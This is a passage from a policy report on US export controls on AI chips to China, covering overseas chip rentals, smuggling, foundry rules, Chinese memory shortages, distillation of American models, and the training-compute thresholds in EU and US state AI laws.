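Individual contracts are the most reliable evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought them in 32 racks. At National Law Review's figure of 2,592,000 TPP per rack, that comes to about 83 million TPP, or seven times the new threshold. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, had secured most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips from Datasection, a Japanese data centre company. Even just over half of those chips would provide more than 20 times the threshold.

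These two contracts also show why the Diffusion Rule might not have stopped the renting. Indosat's racks would have used only about a tenth of Indonesia's allocation, and Japan was one of the 18 allies, so it had no cap. A cap on a country's chips makes them scarcer for everyone there, but a Chinese company that pays well can still rent them. A limit based on the customer fits the problem better, provided the data centre can tell who the customer is.

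Spending plans suggest a larger total but are weaker evidence. In January 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $6.8 billion outside China that year on computing to train models. Plans may change, and a sum like this can include buildings, power and networking as well as chips. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) cites Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, as saying that leading Chinese companies could use data centres in places such as Southeast Asia because older Nvidia chips and domestic ones were not good enough for them. His comment is evidence that these companies have a reason to rent computing, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much they rent.

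Regional import totals are the least useful measure, because companies that the controls never restricted were investing in Southeast Asia too. In May 2024 alone, Microsoft said it would spend $2.2 billion on cloud and AI in Malaysia, and Google announced $2 billion.

The contracts are not enough to calculate a leakage rate. They put the increase outside the rule's reach at a minimum of roughly 10,000 Blackwell chips, but the rate also depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought at home without the controls. Some of the rented computing might have gone abroad anyway, for example to serve ByteDance's foreign users. The contracts do show that leakage was large enough to matter to individual labs. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, INF Tech's chips alone could perform 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks.

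### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS calls the new rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, which is a reasonable argument for chips that have not yet been shipped. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict an export because of how the buyer will use it, and selling a server to a data centre that will rent it to a Chinese lab fits that description.

The rule is harder to justify for chips that are already abroad. WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to be regulating a service when one foreign company rents computing power to another. BIS answers that a change in how a chip is used counts as a transfer within a country, which the export regulations already cover. That reasoning might apply to the Thai data centre that takes on a Chinese customer after the rule begins, but it applies less well to a data centre that has had the same Chinese customer since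 2024, because the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a data centre would violate by continuing without a licence.

The claim about the 2023 rule is even more open to challenge. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". A company accused of breaking the rule in 2024 could cite the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions to argue that it had no fair warning. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. This is awkward for BIS but does not prove that it lacked them. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm authority they believe they already have, because a clear statute is easier to defend in court.

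Challenging the rule directly in court would be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so an opponent would probably have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. It may be easier to dispute the rule when BIS tries to penalise someone under it. Until then, many companies may comply with a rule they consider unlawful, because a data centre that loses access to Nvidia's chips would gain little from winning in court years later.

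BIS's press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies within the administration disagreed about issuing it. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the timing to a scandal at Nvidia, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China rejects the allegation, and Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. If Doshi is right, the four years between the first chip controls and this rule are a poor measure of how quickly BIS can respond to a workaround, because the agency knew about the problem for much of that time and the timing of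 its action depended on politics.

### Arguments for and against the rule

Renting a chip abroad is a close substitute for buying one, so a ban on sales alone mainly changes a Chinese lab's costs. BIS argues that computing on this scale can help a rival state develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and support military intelligence. None of these uses depends on where the chips are. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the rule will make advanced chips more expensive for Chinese AI companies and slow their innovation.

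Li also gave a reason to doubt the rule's longer-term effect: Chinese chipmakers now have the whole domestic market to themselves. Labs that rent Nvidia chips abroad have less reason to put up with weaker Chinese ones, so closing off the rentals sends their money to Nvidia's Chinese rivals. How much this matters depends on how soon those rivals can expand. Triolo told Pak that they had been unable to meet demand but that this could start to change in 2027. The rule is therefore likely to bind most in its first year or so, before domestic supply catches up.

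Renting also gives the United States some control that selling does not, because the owner of a data centre can monitor customers and cut them off. No one outside China can do this with a smuggled or Chinese-made chip. On this view, Washington should have allowed rentals and required providers to report them. The argument is strongest for providers that cooperate with American officials, and weaker for an operator that does not know who is behind the shell company renting its servers. The new rule leaves room for a compromise, because BIS can grant licences case by case and could require reporting as a condition. BIS's licensing decisions over the next few months will show whether the rule works as a ban or as supervised access.

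The rule also burdens countries it does not target. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought their chips lawfully and now have to replace their Chinese customers, obtain licences or risk losing future supplies. Every foreign data centre that buys American chips also has to investigate who owns its customers, even if it never intended to serve China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said that China would take "necessary measures", VOA reports. The rule came out the week President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

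Chinese companies could also split their rentals into smaller ones, much as buyers in the 1990s assembled clusters from smaller computers. BIS counts linked sites together, but it relies on data centres to report the links and on sellers to notice when several small customers belong to the same Chinese group. It is harder for inspectors to trace who is logged in to the chips than to count the chips in a building.

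### The annual defence bill

Congress may soon limit remote access to advanced chips by statute. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy law, which has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Another, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still have to pass it.

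Depending on its wording, the law could settle much of the argument about BIS's authority, at least for future rentals. It would help BIS less in disputes about rentals from before it passed. A statute would also protect the limit from a later administration that wanted to drop it, the way the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply.

Statutes, however, are slow to change, as the computer-speed threshold that Congress set in 1997 showed. If the defence bill fixes a number such as 12,000,000 TPP, Congress would have to act again whenever faster chips made it out of date. A statute that lets BIS regulate remote access and set the threshold itself would avoid this, but a future administration could then set the threshold so high that it no longer restricts anyone.

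## Other responses to chip limits: diversion, domestic chips and distillation

Besides renting chips abroad, Chinese developers have smuggled them in, had their own chip designs made in foreign factories, bought Chinese chips and trained their models on the outputs of American models. Each of these responses weakens the American limit without proving that the limit has stopped binding. A company that pays several times the normal price for a smuggled server would probably buy more if the limit were slightly looser.

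### Diversion through third countries

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The equivalence is based on 8-bit computing speed, so one B200 counts as more than two H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

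Epoch estimated total smuggling in two ways. It began with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave 700,000. Both estimates rely on some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Two companies' cases account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch put at anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

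According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as one office recording where goods were made instead of where they last left port.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. If this counts only the chips' own power, it could mean 1.5 million B200s, or about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, twice the top of Epoch's range. If it also counts servers and cooling, at 1.4 kilowatts per H100, it would mean about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, well within the range. SemiAnalysis did not publish its conversion, and its total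 may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Smuggled chips could add half as much again to China's legal supply of AI computing, and China's supply is what the controls are meant to limit. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing is only about 3 percent of the world's total, but China's legal supply is small too. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", and in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put diversion at less than half of one percent of controlled products in recent court cases.

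Smuggling has not ended the shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese buyers had agreed to pay Nvidia $27,000 per H200, or $216,000 for eight, though a server also needs other parts. If smugglers could easily supply more, competition among them should have kept the price much closer to $216,000.

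### The five-country licence

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries. BIS will decide case by case and consider how well the country enforces its own export controls, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the chips' recipients, destinations, quantity and total processing performance (TPP) each month. Google can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor buying the same chips needs one.

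A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS chose the five countries because it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion there, and that the Commerce Department can add others. Holland & Knight notes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only preapproved companies.

This rule extension is based on location, so it has the usual weakness that diversion can move to a country not on the list. In one case that Taiwanese authorities are pursuing, 74 servers with B300 chips allegedly reached China after the exporters had declared Japan as the destination. The licence should help more with large buyers. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch cites. The other 50,000 did not necessarily go to China, but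 with a licence file for each purchase, officials could ask where they are.

### Chinese designs made in foreign factories

A Chinese company can also design an AI chip and order it from a foreign foundry such as TSMC. Foundries have trouble policing these orders because they may not know what the finished product will do. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and the packaging firms that assemble and test chips. These companies had to presume that certain advanced processors were restricted data centre chips. They could overcome the presumption in several ways, including by using statements from approved manufacturers about the finished chip.

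The November 2026 rule removes two of these ways for designers in China, in certain other countries and in the five that now need a licence. It also covers designers whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by opening a design office elsewhere. Unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized", the foundry or packaging firm now generally needs a licence to ship the chips covered by the presumption anywhere in the world.

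The limit now depends on who designed the chip as well as its speed and destination. This will also affect companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so their orders face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

This part of the rule should be harder to get around than the limits on shipping, because a designer who loses access to TSMC cannot easily find another advanced foundry. The main alternative is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, so tighter foundry rules increase demand for Chinese manufacturing.

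### From logic chips to memory

China still makes far fewer AI chips than American companies buy. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reported that SMIC was expected to make about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors in 2025, when American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. For 2026, David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, against 6.89 million for the United States. The 2025 and 2026 figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first count chips and the second count computing power. A B300 is equivalent to roughly 2.3 H100s, so Huawei's 2026 output would be 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is higher, at 480,000.

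Memory now seems to be Huawei's scarcest input for AI chips. An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the logic busy. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used them all for Ascend logic, it could make tens of millions of pieces a year. But no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei has announced its own HBM but has not disclosed who makes it.

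A processor is useless without its memory, so logic and memory are close to the fixed-proportions case. If memory is short, the shadow price of more logic capacity is close to zero. This is how SMIC can have the capacity to make tens of millions of processors while Huawei delivers the equivalent of at most 160,000 B300s.

Rising prices are another sign of the memory shortage. In September 2026, Huawei quoted more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Its rival Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) adds that the price of the Ascend 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000.

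American controls explain only part of the rise in Chinese chip prices. The United States tightened its limits on HBM exports to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies have since bought Korean and American HBM on the grey market at a higher price. But memory is in short supply worldwide, so Chinese chips would probably have become more expensive anyway. The premium that Chinese buyers pay over the world price for HBM would be a better measure of how much the controls add to the price.

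A lack of manufacturing equipment may be behind the memory shortage. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026) reports that CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, is preparing to produce an advanced type called HBM3E, but that only a little over 20 percent of the chips it makes are usable. Restrictions on foreign tools could be the cause, or CXMT may be new to a difficult product. If the problem is inexperience, the usable share should rise on the machines CXMT already has, and an increase from 20 to 60 percent would triple output. If the share stays low for a year or two, equipment is more likely the problem.

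Developers can also reduce the memory and arithmetic their models need. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data a chip must read for each word it generates, as OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* explains. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, needs about 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor when handling very long texts. Savings like these make each chip more useful, but the chip limit still binds because a lab can use the freed capacity to run a larger model or serve more users. DeepSeek still plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which would cost about $6 billion at Huawei's September price.

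### Beijing and the H200

When the United States loosened its limit on selling the H200 to China, China imposed its own limit on the chip. The January 2026 US rule allowed case-by-case sales to China of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, whose 20,919 TPP is just under the rule's ceiling of 21,000. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year.

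Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). In the week that Washington cleared the sales, Chinese customs told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), the US Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, of the 3.4 million that companies had sought. In July a Commerce official said that very few had shipped.

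By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to CNA. Their combined computing power nearly equals Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so it was Beijing's limit that kept these chips from mainland buyers. The binding limit was still at the layer of chip sales, but it had moved from Washington to Beijing.

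The ban was partial. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training but should use Chinese chips for inference. This looks like industrial policy. Beijing let in some foreign chips for the work that Chinese chips do least well and reserved much of the remaining market for domestic producers. Officials may also have wanted leverage in trade talks.

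Despite Beijing's refusal, Chinese companies acted as if they still needed American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that they could lawfully buy, worth over $35 billion at list price. Orders can exaggerate demand, because buyers who expect rationing ask for more than they need. The tripling of grey-market prices is better evidence of demand, though for the H200 it reflects Beijing's limit as well as Washington's.

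### Distillation

Distillation gives a lab some of the benefit of chips it does not have. An American company spends heavily on computing to build a strong model, and a Chinese developer then trains its own model on the American model's answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a November 2026 report, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one 2024 example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but they are much weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because most of the projects Reuters describes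 aimed to improve smaller ones.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models "at an industrial scale", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Shepard (2026), *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The agencies alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens, or pieces of text, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024 (MeriTalk, *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*). Their central claim was that distillation was a core part of several companies' strategy and had narrowed the gap with American models while reducing computing costs (ExecutiveGov (2026), *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*).

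China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. At private talks in Chengdu in July, however, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters.

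Sources in the same Reuters report disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them gave a measurement, and both sides have a stake in the answer.

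The volume of text also doesn't show how much distillation helped. Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, but they could still account for a large share of the improvement, because a few thousand well-chosen solutions can teach a model a way of reasoning that would have taken a lot of computing to discover.

Distillation also complicates claims about Chinese efficiency. Just Security argues that these efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, citing DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million to train. That figure is close to the cost of the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model at $2 per chip-hour. It excludes whatever American companies spent on any model whose answers DeepSeek used.

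If the US official is right, distillation weakens chip controls through access to finished models, a layer the controls were never designed to cover. The agencies advised American developers to detect suspicious use, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence. This would extend the limit through private companies' decisions, without a new law.

### Whether the chip limit still binds

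Chinese developers were supposed to fall behind under chip controls but came close to the frontier, which some take as evidence that the controls have failed. The argument that the controls bind is based on China's limited supply of computing. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other companies have publicly described a shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, a falling share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled and rented chips and estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's supply. The two estimates may count Chinese-made chips differently, but together they suggest that workarounds have greatly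 increased China's share while leaving it far below the American share.

A country with a shortage of chips can still train good models. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 100,000 is less than 4 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate. A country with an eighth of the world's computing power can therefore support a few very large training runs, if one company can gather enough chips. The shortage would have more effect on how many experiments its labs can run and how many users they can serve.

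Benchmark scores alone cannot separate the two readings, but other observations could.

| Observation | If the limit no longer matters | If it still binds |
|---|---|---|
| Price of restricted chips in China | Close to the price elsewhere | Much higher |
| What labs do if Beijing releases the H200s | Replace Chinese chips and keep their plans | Train larger models or serve more users |
| Lag in experiments and services | About the same as the lag in model quality | Larger |
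| Use of Chinese chips for training | Labs choose them even when Nvidia's are available | Labs use them mainly when they cannot get Nvidia's |

The price evidence already suggests that the limit on chips is binding, and so do analysts' comments to AFP. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, the analysts said that Chinese companies still train on Nvidia's chips and that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering. But a limit can bind without achieving much. This evidence shows that the controls raise Chinese developers' costs, but it is little help in estimating how much better Chinese models would be without them.

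To learn that, researchers would need to see what happens when one workaround closes and the others stay open. If American developers blocked most distillation and Chinese models fell further behind over the next few releases, the US official's explanation would look stronger. If the gap stayed the same, engineering and the chips that Chinese labs already have would explain more of their progress. The comparison would be cleanest before February 2027, when the cloud rule's grace period for existing data centres ends, because after that a slowdown could come from either the rule or the block on distillation.

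## Training-compute thresholds and the capability they miss

Chip limits restrict how much computing a developer can get. Other rules apply once a developer uses a given amount of computing to train a single model. A developer that crosses one of the thresholds below can keep training but takes on duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. The thresholds all rely on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable and therefore riskier. If a developer can raise capability in ways that don't count toward a threshold, a model can stay under it and still be as risky as one above it.

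### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Compute test | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | The Commission can designate other models by capability or impact | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations required reports to the government | Separate reporting for large computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
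| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |

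The EU reserves its strictest duties for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer cannot measure these capabilities before a model exists, but it can plan how much computing to use for training, so the AI Act presumes them above 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not started. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

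Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. That year the EU postponed other parts of the Act but kept these rules on their original timetable, according to National Law Review.

President Biden's October 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order also covered computing clusters that had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second and could exceed 10^20 operations a second. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a later federal order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models with no compute threshold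 and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to include.

California, New York and Illinois have adopted the 10^26 figure. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives California's definition, which the other two states follow closely. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework. A start-up that spends investors' money on a very large training run but sells little therefore has fewer duties. Illinois will also require the larger companies to hire independent auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

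New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose computing cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the switch to California's revenue test. The cost test would have worked less well over time, because the same number of operations could have fallen inside or outside the law depending on the arithmetic precision and the price of renting chips. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. With 8-bit arithmetic, the chips run twice as fast and the cost falls to $70 million.

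Developers can't escape these rules by relocating. According to Crowell & Moring, the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The EU's rules cover anyone who puts a model on the EU market. To avoid them, a developer has to keep its models away from users in those places or keep its training compute below the thresholds.

### What goes into the count

A standard approximation puts the computing for a training run at 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens of training text. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, use the same formula. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs:

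6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the EU's threshold, but the Commission treats any later improvement by the developer, even after release, as work on the same model and adds the computing used to the total. If the developer spends another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and learns from its scores, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total also includes computing used to generate synthetic training data. The state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

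Regulators mostly have to rely on the developer's own figure for total training compute. According to Ansari's hardware paper, neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check it.

Training compute is harder to count when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, the modifying company becomes responsible for the new version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed thresholds apply if the company cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic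 risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

| Original model | Modifier becomes responsible above |
|---|---|
| Meta's largest Llama 3 model, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites the Austrian regulator RTR for the Llama figure, which is an estimate. Under this test, a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model, more than the EU's threshold for a whole new model, without becoming responsible for the result. A company that knows the original model's training compute can also use almost four times as much compute as one that doesn't before it becomes responsible.

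The American state laws have no such fraction. They count the original training run plus later changes that "the developer" makes to an existing model. If a small company fine-tunes someone else's 10^26 model, it is unclear whether the original run counts towards the company's total. Under an earlier draft of the Illinois bill, the original developer was not responsible for an outsider's modified version, and the outsider was responsible if it met the definition itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, deleted that passage, leaving the question to regulators or courts.

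### How capability grows outside the count

Modifying a model can add far more capability than the share of computing used would suggest. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it needed about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 model into R1, which reasons at length before answering. That was about 5 percent of the chip-hours used for V3's final training. R1 scored about 80 percent on a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 39 percent for V3. If another company had done the same work on V3, whose weights are public, the computing it used would have been far below the one-third threshold.

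Distillation, which Chinese labs and many others use, also leaves some computing uncounted. A student model can benefit from the computing used to train its teacher, but the state definitions do not mention the teacher's training run. The EU's recital on synthetic data covers the computing used to generate the teacher's answers, which is usually tiny compared with the computing used to train the teacher.

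Better algorithms lower the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. At a factor of 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^25 in about two years. At a factor of 2 it would take a little over three years, and at a factor of 6 about 15 months.

Developers have also been increasing the training compute of frontier models four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold increasingly covers models that are no longer near the frontier and misses models as capable as those that worried legislators when they chose the number. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

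Finally, a developer or customer can use more inference compute. The compute used to generate tokens during reinforcement learning counts toward the training total, but the compute used to generate tokens for customers after release does not. Customers can often choose how much reasoning a model does. Google, for example, offers four levels for its Gemini 3 models.

### How well inference replaces training

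The two-input example earlier in this report left open how far inference can make up for less training. In February 2025, Runze Liu of Shanghai AI Laboratory and colleagues reported a test of this in mathematics. They had small models write many partial solutions to a problem, while a separate model scored the steps and picked the most promising. On two sets of competition problems, a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters using this search beat a Llama model with 405 billion parameters answering without it.

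Meta said it trained the small model on up to 9 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The large model took about 3.8 × 10^25, or roughly 220 times as much. Generating a token takes about 2 × N operations, so the small model can generate about 125 tokens with the compute the large model needs for one. On these problems, extra inference made up for the roughly 220-fold difference in training compute, and the small model's training compute was far below the EU's threshold.

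This is probably close to the best case for inference. Meta used larger Llama models to help train the small one, so the small model's training-compute count leaves out some of the computing behind it. The model that scored the steps also had to be trained. Competition problems have definite answers, which makes it relatively easy to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Generating many attempts helps much less with a task like writing a business plan if nobody can tell which attempt is best.

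More inference compute also brings diminishing returns. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write that accuracy commonly rises in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute. If ten times as much compute raises a score from 50 to 60 percent, reaching 70 percent takes another tenfold increase. The gain also depends on the task's difficulty and the original model's strength.

Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. That gap is similar in size to the Llama result, but Ansari did not measure it, and one comparison in mathematics does not establish it for other work. Training and inference compute are therefore partial substitutes, and how easily one replaces the other varies by task.

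The number of tasks matters as well. Suppose that the model with 100 billion parameters makes 100 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × 1,000,000 tokens = 2 × 10^17 FLOP

That equals about 34 minutes on one H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed, which costs a little over a dollar at $2 an hour. The developer would have to solve 45 million such problems before inference used as much computing as the original training run. Someone with a few very valuable problems can therefore buy a lot of extra capability cheaply, while a company serving millions of users has to pay for it on every request. This substitution weakens a threshold meant to catch a model that could help with one catastrophic attack more than it weakens one meant to catch mass-market products.

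### Avoidance and drift

A capable model may fall below a threshold because the developer kept it there on purpose, or because the developer used better algorithms or more inference to save money, without considering the rule. Only the first is displacement caused by the rule, since the second, technical drift, would have happened anyway.

A regulator can discourage avoidance of a training-compute threshold by changing what counts toward it, for example by adding together related training runs. This would not address better algorithms, for which the regulator has to update the threshold or use a different test.

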